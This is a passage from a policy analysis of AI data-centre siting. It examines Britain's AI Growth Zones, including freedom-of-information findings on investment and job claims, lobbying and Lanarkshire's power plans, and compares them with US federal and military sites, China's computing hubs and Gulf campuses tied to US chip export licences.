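The firms' total use rises from 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. Much of the 2030 total comes from the assumed 10% annual growth, which alone would raise use to 209 TWh (118 × 1.1^6). The model divides this 209 TWh, at least 70% of the 2030 total, among regions by their number of data centres, regardless of size. It could therefore assign too much demand to a region with many small data centres and too little to one with a few very large ones.

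Chen and colleagues check their total against the International Energy Agency's forecast of 945 TWh for all data centres. If very large operators use 70% of that and the six firms account for 40% of that share, the firms would use about 265 TWh, which is within the projected range. This checks the total but not where the demand will be. The model also leaves out SpaceXAI, which owns the largest AI site that Epoch tracks.

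The index depends as much on the size of the local power system as on how tightly data centres cluster. If Ireland's demand is around 15 TWh, an index of 0.5 implies about 30 TWh of supply. Texas also has more than 15 TWh of demand, but its index is below 0.10, which implies over 150 TWh of supply. Moving 6 TWh of demand from Ireland to Texas would lower Ireland's index by 0.2 and raise Texas's by less than 0.04, even if every new building in Texas were in the same county. On this measure, one large zone on a big grid could cause less stress than several small zones on weak grids.

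A high value doesn't necessarily mean a shortage either, because the index compares demand only with generation inside the region, and Virginia can import electricity from elsewhere in PJM's territory. PJM's own shortfall in reserves makes those imports less reassuring, but Virginia's index doesn't measure that shortfall.

A low index value also does not protect a region from sudden disconnections. Texas does well on the index, but the load losses that led to NERC's May alert occurred on both the Texas and eastern grids, according to Utility Dive. Annual supply and demand are a poor guide to how a data centre will react to a voltage dip lasting a twentieth of a second. A government choosing a site for a zone would need to study both, and its study of voltage responses would have to include the settings of the equipment that tenants plan to install.

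## Britain's AI Growth Zones: the official record and freedom-of-information findings

The British government announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025 as places where firms could get electricity and planning permission for large AI data centres sooner than elsewhere. It has since named five. Firms in the zones get help with grid connections and, in some places, cheaper power, but designation doesn't oblige them to protect their models or open those models to inspection. Most of the investment and jobs that ministers have promised are still forecasts.

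### How a site becomes a zone

According to the trade body techUK, the government asked councils in February 2025 for sites with a grid connection of at least 100 MW, or a clear way to get one. It received more than 200 responses. By the end of April the government had raised the threshold to 500 MW, about two-fifths of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw.

*Investors and local authorities gear up*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement of the formal selection process, allowed applicants to meet the 500 MW test with either an existing connection or "a clear plan for how they will get there". An area can therefore become a zone years before it has the power. The department also considered how ready a site was and how it would affect the local area.

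Culham in Oxfordshire became the first zone in January 2025, before this process began. According to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*, the site was attractive because the closure of a nuclear fusion experiment had freed up a large electricity supply. The other four zones followed between September 2025 and January 2026.

### What firms and councils receive

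*Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a November 2025 policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the programme's terms. Some of the benefits depend on where a zone is.

| Zone | Main sites | Maximum electricity discount | English planning changes and business-rate retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire | Culham | None listed | Yes |
| North East | Blyth, Cobalt Park | £14 per MWh | Yes |
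| North Wales | Anglesey, Trawsfynydd | None listed | No |
| South Wales | Bridgend | None listed | No |
| Lanarkshire | Airdrie | £24 per MWh | No |

All five should get priority for grid connections. When another project leaves the queue, a zone could claim the capacity it gives up. The government also wants to reserve capacity at particular connection points for zones, and is exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations. The department says its whole package will deliver power up to five years sooner.

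Some of that gain may come from making other projects wait longer, because moving a zone up the queue doesn't add capacity to the grid. The department plans to remove speculative projects from the queue first, which would do little harm if they were never going to be built.

The discounts, due from April 2027, depend on bottlenecks in the grid. On windy days Scotland can generate more power than the lines can carry, which adds to the cost of running the system. A data centre in Scotland can use some of the surplus, and the government wants to pass the savings on to it. The department puts the benefit at up to £80 million a year for a 500 MW data centre. At £24 per MWh, that implies 3.3 million MWh a year, or about 76% of what the site would use if it ran at full capacity all year.

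The department promises that other customers won't pay more as a result, but that will depend on details it left to a consultation. A data centre also uses power on calm days, when Scotland may have no surplus, so a discount on every unit could exceed the savings unless the government sets the rate carefully. The department plans a review in 2030.

Planning is devolved, so most of the planning changes apply only in England. National policy would give "significant weight" to the zones, and ministers could protect land for them or take over decisions from councils. The government also set aside £4.5 million for planning experts and advice, and hopes to cut approval times for the largest projects from 18 months to 12. For the three zones in Wales and Scotland, it promises only to work with the devolved governments.

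English councils will keep all the growth in business rates (a tax on commercial property) from their zones for 25 years. The department expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. Each zone can also initially get up to £5 million to help local firms and start-ups use AI.

Lanarkshire instead has a community fund worth up to £543 million over 15 years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *More than 3,400 jobs and targeted support for local communities*. That averages £36 million a year, less than half the maximum electricity discount for a site of its planned size. The fund grows only as data centre capacity comes online, so a half-built site would pay much less.

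### No duties on security or models

Under the published terms, designation as an AI Growth Zone imposes no security duties, gives the UK AI Security Institute no right of access, and sets no conditions on which models a firm trains there. The institute is the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. General laws still apply, and the government could negotiate further terms with individual developers.

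The November paper does give national security as a reason for building data centres in Britain. Having them on British soil should make it easier for courts and regulators to act against an operator. But the government can't tell from a data centre's location what is running on its chips, and a zone could host very large training runs. Under the earlier assumptions about H100s, a training run at a 500 MW site could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about 18 hours.

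Britain appears to be giving away a strong bargaining position. By the earlier estimate, getting power just 2.4 to 7.2 months sooner would cover a security package costing 5% of a cluster's capital. The government is offering power up to five years sooner. That maximum is measured against Britain's slow queue, and a firm that could get power quickly in another country would value the offer less. But the gap is large enough that firms could probably have afforded some security conditions.

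Conditions would also have to apply to the right company. In Lanarkshire, the Scottish firm DataVita is developing the site with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. A security duty on DataVita would cover the site's fences and staff, but a duty to give the institute access to a model would have to apply to CoreWeave's customers.

The government has set up a Delivery Unit to attract investors and keep the zones on schedule. If the government later adds inspections, a separate body should carry them out, as happened with American offshore oil.

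### Where the investment and job figures came from

By January 2026 the government had reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment and more than 15,000 expected jobs across the five zones, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*. *Scotland's first AI growth zone*, a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, gives a higher investment figure, £30 billion, for the North East alone. Lanarkshire accounts for £8.2 billion of the national total, which leaves £20 billion for the other four zones, so the total must exclude at least a third of the North East's £30 billion.

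The likely explanation is that £20 billion of the North East's figure was never committed. That number's origin emerged from research for *Zoned Out* (2026), Spotlight on Corruption's report on who shaped the programme. The anti-corruption group sent 40 freedom-of-information requests to 18 public bodies, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres*.

*Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the department responded by describing the £20 billion as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Its author is a campaigner who advised on *Zoned Out*, so he isn't an independent source, but the Guardian also reported that the £20 billion was "totally hypothetical", according to the law firm CMS.

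Anyone can calculate an investment figure like this for a site with a large power supply, even if no firm wants to build there. At IFP's $45,000 per H100, a spare 500 MW would imply $22.5 billion of investment.

In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told City AM that the government's totals described a pipeline of projects at different stages, and that nobody was claiming the data centres were already running (*AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*). This defence is fair for a project with a developer and a site plan, but not for the £20 billion, which seems to have had no project behind it.

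The department promised 5,000 jobs for the North East in September 2025. After a request from the campaign group Foxglove, it acknowledged that a developer had supplied the estimate. According to EuropeanPowell, the department then reused the figure for South Wales and scaled it down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. It commissioned an outside estimate only for North Wales, from the consultancy Oxford Economics.

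The breakdowns are hard to reconcile:

- In the North East, a minister said 1,600 of the jobs would be direct, of which 1,200 would be in construction and 400 permanent. Construction would account for 24% of the 5,000.
- In Lanarkshire, the department expects about 800 jobs in AI and in running the data centres, with the rest in construction. Construction would account for 76% of the 3,400.

The two zones have different mixes of jobs, which suggests the department didn't simply scale one figure down to get the other. The mixes most likely differ because the North East's total includes about 3,400 indirect jobs, at suppliers and local businesses, while Lanarkshire's announcement describes every job as either construction or AI and operations. According to Dods Political Intelligence, the government told questioners that it had made no specific assumptions about where indirect jobs would be,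 so the totals don't show how many jobs would go to local people.

The 400 permanent jobs in the North East average about 40 for each of ten data centres, which is in line with the small number of people data centres usually employ.

### What planning permissions can show

The property data firm Search Acumen used a freedom-of-information request to count relevant planning permissions in areas with AI Growth Zones. Data Centre Review published the results for two of those areas.

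| Council area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Zone named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Oxfordshire, which includes Culham | 8 | 5 | 1 | January 2025 |
| North Tyneside, which includes Cobalt Park | Not given | 4 | 10 | September 2025 |

These numbers are not enough to conclude that designation slowed development in Oxfordshire or sped it up in the North East. Many of the North Tyneside projects were already going through the planning system before September, so the zone can't have prompted them.

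South Oxfordshire's decline also began before Culham became a zone. Permissions fell by three-eighths between 2023 and 2024, and the same proportional fall the next year would have left about three in 2025. If permissions are independent of one another, an area that averages three a year will get one or none in about one year in five. The earlier decline and chance could therefore account for the drop to one.

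These counts are also limited as a measure of the policy because they cover whole council areas rather than the zones and give a small extension the same weight as a 500 MW campus. Firms may also be preparing large applications that take more than a year to appear, or waiting for clarity on grid and electricity terms. Andrew Lloyd, Search Acumen's managing director, said many of the projects were classified as minor and often still awaited a decision.

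A better test would track the capacity approved and built in the zones over several years and compare it with the capacity at similar sites whose applications failed. The roughly 200 areas that responded in early 2025 could provide those comparison sites if the government published their names and how it ranked them.

The North East offers stronger evidence about additionality because the timing is clear. According to EuropeanPowell, ten large data centres in the region received permission in March 2025, six months before the zone existed, and no more were planned. These appear to be the £10 billion campus in Northumberland, so they are separate from the ten permissions in North Tyneside. The designation can't have prompted the application for that campus. It could still help by getting the buildings connected sooner or reassuring lenders, and researchers would have to measure those effects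 from connection dates and financing terms.

### Who met ministers

*Zoned Out* covers meetings between July 2024 and June 2026. Spotlight on Corruption found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on data centres were with businesses or trade associations. Ministers met 137 different businesses, some of them several times. The UA.News headline incorrectly gives this as 137 meetings. Ministers met no environmental organisations. They met two community groups, in both cases after deciding to designate the area.

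The department seems to have developed its published plans mostly in conversation with industry. According to EuropeanPowell's account of the report, all 30 outside parties that ministers met about AI infrastructure in the three months before the November 2025 paper were businesses. Research institutes and the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, had their meeting two working days before the government published its original AI plan, which was probably too late to change much.

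Ministers and the most senior civil servants held one meeting with local authorities before naming their areas as zones. The government held no national consultation, whereas Spotlight on Corruption says Germany, Canada and Ireland consulted widely on their data centre strategies and ended up with stronger environmental requirements. A government working group on sustainability met only once between its creation and July 2026.

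Developers ran some consultations themselves. QTS, the developer of the Northumberland campus, sent 115,000 leaflets across the North East. In Bridgend, the developer Vantage asked residents why they thought data centres were important to Wales, which presupposes that residents thought so.

Spotlight counts 38 former ministers and senior officials who took jobs with AI companies. One was Imran Shafi, the department's director of AI opportunities, who became chief strategy officer of the data centre company Nscale in June 2025. The department published its advice on that appointment, and taking such a job isn't evidence of wrongdoing. But officials who can expect to work for the firms they are trying to attract may be less inclined to impose conditions on those firms.

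In the reply that UA.News published, the government didn't dispute the numbers. A spokesperson said data centres must create British jobs, benefit communities, use clean energy and consume water responsibly, and that the government sought to work with industry, councils, environmental groups and communities.

Meeting records show access, and Spotlight on Corruption cautioned in an earlier study, *Levelling the playing field* (2025), that access doesn't always mean direct influence. It thought, however, that hearing some arguments more than others was likely to affect how ministers saw a problem. Any government planning data centres will need to talk to the firms that build them, so a share of 84% might be normal for infrastructure policy. Spotlight's summary gives no comparable figure for roads or power stations.

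The records also have large gaps. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) points out that ministers don't have to report contact by WhatsApp, email or impromptu phone call, and that special advisers don't have to declare meetings with lobbyists. The prime minister's business aide reportedly held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. Junior officials may also have met residents or environmental groups, but Spotlight's count covers only ministers and the top two ranks of the civil service.

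The content of the meetings would be better evidence than their number. Spotlight obtained minutes of discussions with CoreWeave, Nvidia, Arm and Nscale. The minutes contain no reference to local or environmental issues, but the government had redacted parts of them. Transparency International UK found more detail in Scotland's lobbying records, which list 103 meetings on AI with Scottish ministers and members of parliament since 2022. Lobbyists argued for more use of AI or more AI infrastructure in 63% of those meetings and discussed AI's risks in 9%.

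These findings suggest that a tenant whom an inspector wanted to penalise would probably have much better access to ministers than local residents or environmental groups do. They do not prove that lobbying kept security duties out of the zones.

### The power supply in Lanarkshire

DataVita promised 500 MW of data centre capacity in Lanarkshire, connected directly to more than 1 GW of new wind, solar and battery capacity. The renewables would generate more energy than the data centres used, according to Data Centre & Network News' *DataVita's North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone*. In July 2026 the Guardian reported that the project had no prospect of meeting its renewables promise by 2030.

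The newspaper had obtained internal documents and correspondence through freedom-of-information requests. According to Arab48's *اسكتلندا* (2026), a detailed Arabic summary of the investigation, these documents indicated that the government and the developers knew about a problem with the site's power supply while they continued to advertise the renewables. In February, Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, acknowledged that power was still a key issue for the project.

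Land is one obstacle, since the wind and solar farms could need 40 to 100 square kilometres and DataVita's planning applications covered about two. The company's two existing data centres together drew about 25 MW from the grid, and it gave no evidence that it had close to 1 GW of its own renewable capacity.

Even with the land, the planned wind and solar farms would probably fall well short. Morning Star quotes a critic's estimate that they would supply only half the site's needs on average, and a rough calculation gives a similar answer:

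- 400 MW of solar panels at 10% of capacity, a typical British figure, would average 40 MW.
- 800 MW of wind turbines at 30% of capacity would average 240 MW.
- 500 MW of computing at full load, plus 15% for cooling and other equipment, would need 575 MW.
- The renewables would therefore supply 280 MW out of 575 MW, or about 49%.

A site running below full load would do better, but it would have to average less than half its capacity to break even. Batteries could shift energy from windy hours to calm ones but would not add to the total.

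DataVita replied that its strategy combined new renewables, private power lines and a connection to Scotland's grid, and that delivery depended on commercial agreements, planning consent and grid access. The government said the site would connect to the public grid and get its power overwhelmingly from renewable sources. That might be achievable given how much wind power Scotland has, but it is different from promising that the site will have its own supply, and it means the project needs a place in the connection queue.

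An engineering analyst who had advised several zone projects told the Guardian that the figures behind many schemes were "at best indicative, and at worst complete bunk". The analyst was anonymous, so it is hard to know how widely that applies. In Lanarkshire, at least, a power plan passed the selection process although the developer was far from able to carry it out.

### Contracts and construction so far

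Lanarkshire has made the clearest financial progress. In August 2026 DataVita secured £300 million to expand one data centre and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*. The lenders include ING, Santander and the Scottish National Investment Bank. The state-owned National Wealth Fund is guaranteeing £202 million, so the public is taking on much of the risk.

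The package amounts to less than 4% of the £8.2 billion announced for the zone. It should bring about 600 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones, according to IBTimes UK's *North Lanarkshire Residents Fear Rural Life Will Be Destroyed*. The same article reports that DataVita's Airdrie site runs at 12 MW. That is about 2% of the planned 500 MW. Scottish Construction Now's *DataVita submits plans for third data centre at Chapelhall* reports that the company has since applied to build another data centre nearby.

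In South Wales, the AI infrastructure company Nebius has agreed to put equipment in Vantage's Newport campus, the first commercial commitment to use capacity in that zone. Narayan said in March that construction had begun in some places in the North East. Dell is moving its Scottish team to Lanarkshire, but to an office rather than a data centre.

The programme is less than two years old, and few large data centres go from announcement to full operation that quickly. But in April 2025 the government hoped to have construction under way at the newly chosen sites by the end of that year. The contracts and financing since then cover a small part of what the government announced.

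### Local opposition and the new government

Residents near the DataVita sites worry about construction noise, damage, and pressure on electricity and water supplies. Some fear that the buildings will overwhelm a quiet rural area. DataVita says its closed-loop cooling will keep water use low, which addresses the concern about water but not the size of the buildings.

Opposition is also strong outside the zones. A proposed 600 MW data centre at Auchertool in Fife has drawn more than 1,600 objections, and over 26,000 people have signed a petition against a 450 MW project in North Wales, according to TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*. People can sign a petition from anywhere, so the second figure is weak evidence of how nearby residents feel.

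Scottish politicians have responded. Bella Caledonia's *Big Tech and the Myths of the Green Data Centre* (2026) reports that the governing Scottish National Party's council passed a motion in July to freeze all new data centres. In September the Scottish Parliament backed what TechRadar calls a de facto moratorium on the largest ones. Councils must now tell Scottish ministers about any application for a new data centre above 50 MW within seven days of validating it. A campus that grows through several smaller applications might not be covered by that rule.

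These decisions could matter more to Lanarkshire than its zone status. The UK government can offer the site cheaper electricity and a better place in the grid queue, but it can't grant planning permission in Scotland.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has promised to move more economic decisions out of London. He has also put a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, under Lord Vallance, who reports directly to him. Dods Political Intelligence notes that these plans may conflict over the zones, because devolution gives local leaders more say while the taskforce strengthens central control. The government hasn't confirmed which department will run the Delivery Unit.

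The most concrete change under discussion is a "covenant" for data centre developers, which emerged in October. Firms that invest in local communities and meet standards on sustainability and energy use could get faster planning and priority for grid connections. The community benefits could include payments to residents or money for local infrastructure, but the government has not settled the details.

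This would bring Britain closer to the kind of exchange IFP proposed for the United States. The conditions reported so far concern neighbours and the environment, not the security of model weights or access for the AI Security Institute. Ministers would find it easier to add conditions on security and access before firms get their grid connections.

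## Federal sites in the United States, computing hubs in China and campuses in the Gulf

Britain offers firms in its zones faster access to power without requiring security measures in return. Governments elsewhere have steered large data centres in other ways. The US government is the landlord on federal land, so it can write duties into the lease, although it has published very few. China's central planners chose regions and set targets for them. The Gulf states choose their own sites, but they need American chips, to which Washington has attached security and reporting duties.

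### From sixteen federal sites to a handful of negotiations

In April 2025 the US Department of Energy identified 16 of its own sites that might suit AI data centres. In July it narrowed the list to four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It chose them partly for their existing infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands*.

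The department then asked for bids. Firms had about two months to reply for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, and three for Paducah, according to dates compiled by the law firm Perkins Coie. The table gives the latest known status of these four sites and adds Portsmouth, Ohio.

| Site | Latest known position | Planned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | Developer chosen for lease talks, July 2026 | 1 GW |
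| Paducah | Developer chosen, July 2026; lease still to be signed in August | 1.8 GW |
| Oak Ridge | Department turning down bids for now, August 2026 | None |
| Idaho | At least one bidder awaiting approval, February 2026 | None announced |
| Portsmouth | Partnership announced, March 2026; lease still to be signed in August | 10 GW |

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the nuclear weapons programme, picked the engineering contractor Amentum for Savannah River. Amentum would build a data centre with about 2 GW of its own generation, starting with gas and moving to nuclear. NNSA (2026) stresses that the selection is not a lease award, and a deal still depends on negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations. Under NNSA's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the tenant would finance, own, operate and eventually dismantle everything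 it built, while the government kept the land.

Plans for Paducah are more detailed. The investment firm Brookfield would develop and run the campus, and NextEra Energy would build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. According to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, the partners add these together as 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation resources", but batteries only store electricity. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) promises that the project will supply more power than the campus needs. On paper it would, but with the campus at its full 1.8 GW, the gas plant would have only 0.2 GW to spare.

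The $100 billion investment is also not fully settled. A Brookfield spokesperson said 30% would go on the buildings and power plant and the rest on servers, chips and other equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the space, so about $70 billion is for equipment to serve customers nobody has named. State regulators must also approve the power agreement. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while the partners say 2032.

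Portsmouth is by far the largest of these projects, although the department left it off its shortlist of four. A consortium led by Japan's SoftBank and the utility American Electric Power plans a 10 GW data centre there, with 9.2 GW of gas generation. Japan has promised $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement with the United States, and this financing seems to have mattered more than the shortlist.

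A place on the shortlist does not guarantee that a site will be developed. The department received bids for Oak Ridge by its December 2025 deadline but later turned them down. A spokesman told Pounds (*DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*) that the department would concentrate on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later. The two surrounding counties have adopted two-year moratoriums, but these don't apply in the city of Oak Ridge, so they are at most part of the explanation.

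The status of the Idaho site is harder to establish. The construction firm Clayco (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium proposing a nuclear-powered data centre there, "pending DOE approval". This is a bidder's own account and does not cover rival bids.

### Security terms in federal leases

President Biden's revoked order would have required firms on federal land to submit security plans and accept duties to protect model weights. The Department of Energy's announcements since then list different priorities. Its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, which covers Oak Ridge, lists technological readiness, financial viability and plans for getting permits as the criteria for judging bids. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* gives the same criteria for that site. The full bidding documents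 and the leases may contain further requirements, but none of the leases is public.

The most specific security term reported so far is a restriction on foreign ownership of tenants at Oak Ridge, which currently has none. It comes from a summary by Sweetspot, a service that tracks federal contracts. The summary doesn't specify which countries the restriction covers. If it covered allies and the department applied it at every site, SoftBank's role at Portsmouth would presumably need an exemption. Restricting foreign ownership also wouldn't ensure that tenants store their model weights securely.

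Inspection rights are more promising. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Perkins Coie, explains that the Army's leases for data centres let the agency inspect the property and require the developer to restore it when the lease ends. Private landlords usually have narrower rights. But like other site inspections, those under the Army's leases would help an agency check the property but not the models tenants train there.

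Controls are much stronger when the government buys computing from the site. Federal contracts typically require incident reports, audits and security controls such as the Defense Department's contractor certification, which is also on IFP's list. A firm that gives the government false information may be liable under the False Claims Act or barred from federal work.

An agency could therefore impose many of IFP's standards by becoming a customer, but these duties would cover only the government's work. If the government rents one hall and an AI developer trains a model in the next, the contract might secure only the government's hall. At Paducah, as in Lanarkshire, a duty on the site's developer would not automatically bind its customers.

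### Whether federal land brings power sooner

Firms accept conditions in exchange for speed, so these sites' appeal to firms depends heavily on how quickly they can supply electricity. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) compared 31 candidate sites, 12 of them military and 17 belonging to the Department of Energy. Nearly all lacked the generating capacity to run a 1 GW data centre. At that scale, new energy infrastructure would cost roughly as much as the data centre itself.

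These costs are modelled, and RAND found that the ranking changes with the project's size and how firms finance it. Sites in the southwest did best in most scenarios. But the general finding undercuts the idea that the government can bargain with fast access to electricity. On most federal land, a developer gets permission to build a power plant, which a private landowner could perhaps also give.

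Doran and colleagues add that using federal land could be slower. Before it signs an agreement, the Department of Energy must consider its own future need for the land, the environmental effects and the interests of local communities and tribes. A few extra months of review could wipe out the head start that was meant to justify the security spending.

The area around Savannah River gives a rough idea of what firms do without a federal site. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counts 12 data centre projects in the river basin, including plans by OpenAI, Google and Meta, that would together need about 6,325 MW. The federal project accounts for only 1,000 MW (16%), so firms were evidently willing to build in the valley without leasing land from the Department of Energy. Without the federal site, some of Amentum's future customers might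 well have rented space a few miles away.

Several power plants that will serve these projects draw cooling water from the same river. A severe drought could reduce output at more than one of them, though the regional grid also imports electricity.

RAND recommends that agencies check a site's energy supply before inviting bids. It also recommends formal guidelines on who is responsible for security when a private data centre stands on government land, which suggests that this was still unsettled well after bidding had begun.

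### Data centres on military bases

In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases for AI data centers. Two-thirds of the land was at Edwards in California, where the Air Force tests new aircraft. The other bases were Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia, Arnold in Tennessee and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Leases could run up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

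Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says private tenants would finance, build, own and run the data centres, and pay the Air Force rent in cash or in kind. If a data centre had its own power source, the base would have first refusal on its electricity during a grid outage. Another copy of the guidance, from the Air Force Test Center, says the buildings are primarily for commercial use.

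Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence specialist at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, objected to this in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers*. She said that bringing many outsiders onto a base leaves "a lot of room for potential espionage, let alone sabotage". She was particularly concerned about access to training exercises and test facilities, and she doubted that the government would ever regain control of the land. The Air Force replied that it would take proper precautions.

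IFP wants the government to protect the data centre, while Pettyjohn is concerned about the risk it would pose to the base. Both risks are plausible. The Paducah project alone expects about 8,000 construction jobs, and vetting that many people to the standard of a test base would be slow. A separate entrance at the edge of the base would reduce the risk to the base, but the data centre would then benefit less from the base's guards and gates.

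The Air Force also required each bidder to show that it had built three AI data centres drawing at least 100 MW in the previous three years, and to pay the government $250,000. The experience requirement makes a failed project less likely, but it shuts out almost every new entrant.

The Air Force had planned to choose winners by January 2026, but Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reports that the deadline for proposals at Arnold was 29 May and that nobody intended to bid. Arnold had only 274 acres, so the lack of interest there is weak evidence about demand for the larger sites. The Air Force had meanwhile offered about 4,700 more acres at three installations in Alaska (Jamison 2026, *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska*).

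The Army has got further. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data centre company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, though neither deal was final. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* projects that the Fort Bliss data centre will start operating in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and the Dugway one two years later.

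Earlier Army solicitations also covered Fort Hood and Fort Bragg. The Army offered both again in November, along with seven other bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists all nine. The new leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and bids are due by 18 January 2027. The Army will now reject any data centre proposal that doesn't include a power plant. That is a sensible response to the shortage RAND describes, though it makes each project larger and leaves fewer firms able to bid.

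### China's eastern data and western computing

China's government has done much more than the US government to decide where data centres are built. In 2021 and 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other central bodies approved eight national computing hubs containing ten data centre clusters. Four hubs serve the large urban regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu–Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, which have more land and, in most cases, plenty of wind or solar power.

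China's plan, usually translated as "East Data, West Computing", divides computing work by how much delay it can tolerate. Eastern hubs keep services that need an immediate response, while western hubs take storage, backups and large calculations that can wait. Planners also hoped to use more renewable energy, waste less electricity on cooling and bring investment to poorer provinces.

The conditions are mostly targets for the clusters, which planners asked to keep an average of at least 65% of their racks in use. Planners also limited total electricity use. In the west, the limit is 1.2 times what the computing equipment draws, and in the east it is 1.25 times. A later directive called for the hubs to receive at least 60% of China's new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

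These targets don't cover what a model can do or who can copy it. China regulates public AI services mainly through the companies that provide them, wherever their servers are. State telecom operators, private technology firms and local governments own and run the data centres. Officials can presumably enter any of these centres, but the targets give outside auditors no role.

In 2024 the National Data Administration, China's data policy agency, reported that the country's computing hubs had more than 1.95 million standard racks. About 63% were in use, just under the 65% target. Huawei's Horinger site is in the Inner Mongolia hub, and DeepSeek is planning a data centre in the same region.

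A rack in use can still contain idle chips. If a cluster has equipment in 63% of its racks and the chips in them work 30% of the time, it delivers about 19% of what it could with every rack full and busy. The official figure would be 63% however busy the chips were.

Press reports suggest that many Chinese AI data centres were badly underused. MIT Technology Review, citing two Chinese outlets, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity stood idle. Reuters put utilisation at 20% to 30% that July. Neither figure was audited. Both cover data centres across the country, including many local projects outside the national hubs, so they can't show whether designated clusters did better or worse than the rest.

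The reports point to several causes. Local officials had approved data centres to attract growth before they knew who would use them. Some were too far from customers for inference, which became more important as demand for training new models fell short of expectations. Others had chips from different makers that engineers couldn't easily combine into one large cluster.

To correct this, state planners began a national review of the sector, tightened the conditions for new projects and restricted local governments' involvement in small ones, according to Reuters. They were also working on a network that would let data centres sell spare capacity to users elsewhere. Such a network could put some idle machines to use, but it can't shorten the distance to users or turn several small clusters into one suitable for frontier training.

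When no company wanted the US Air Force's land at Arnold, the parcel stayed empty and the government lost little. Chinese officials who built ahead of demand, by contrast, were left with chips that lose value every month. Waiting for private tenants makes a programme slower, but officials learn sooner when nobody wants a site.

### Gulf campuses and the licences for their chips

In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The main project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati firm G42 is building its first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and the first 200 MW was due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia the main company is Humain, owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund.

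The host governments choose these sites and help pay for them. The UAE has been reconsidering the layout of the Abu Dhabi campus since the March 2026 strikes.

The United States has influence over the Gulf campuses because companies need a licence from its Commerce Department to export the most advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that both meet strict security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the detailed terms.

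An American rule from 2024, for example, allowed a foreign data centre to apply for standing approval to import controlled chips. In return, the operator had to describe its customers and its physical and digital security, keep records, report regularly and accept visits from US officials. The main aims were to stop the chips being diverted to China or rented by unauthorised users.

These licences could give Washington a more believable threat than cutting off a site's power, because chips arrive in batches:

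- At roughly 2 kW per chip, including supporting equipment, 35,000 GB300s would draw about 70 MW.
- A 5 GW campus would need about 2.5 million chips.
- Filling it would therefore take around 70 approvals of that size, or a few much larger ones.

If an operator breaks the terms, Washington can hold back the next batch of chips without switching anything off. This works only while the operator wants more American chips and can't get good enough ones elsewhere. This leverage is also weaker if officials approve most of the chips at once, or if the White House values the trade relationship too much to refuse.

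A US official may have a clearer right to inspect chips in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, because a commercial data centre in Texas doesn't need an export licence. That right covers the hardware and its users more than the models.

### The arguments for and against building abroad

Brookings, a Washington think tank, sets out four security concerns in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Some apply to any large data centre, and others arise only abroad.

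- Theft or sabotage: spies or insiders could steal model weights or tamper with equipment. They could also steal some of the chips, since an H100 is small enough to smuggle.
- Foreign jurisdiction: the host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.
- Dependency: a host that holds a large share of American computing could use it as leverage in a dispute, because moving would be slow and expensive.
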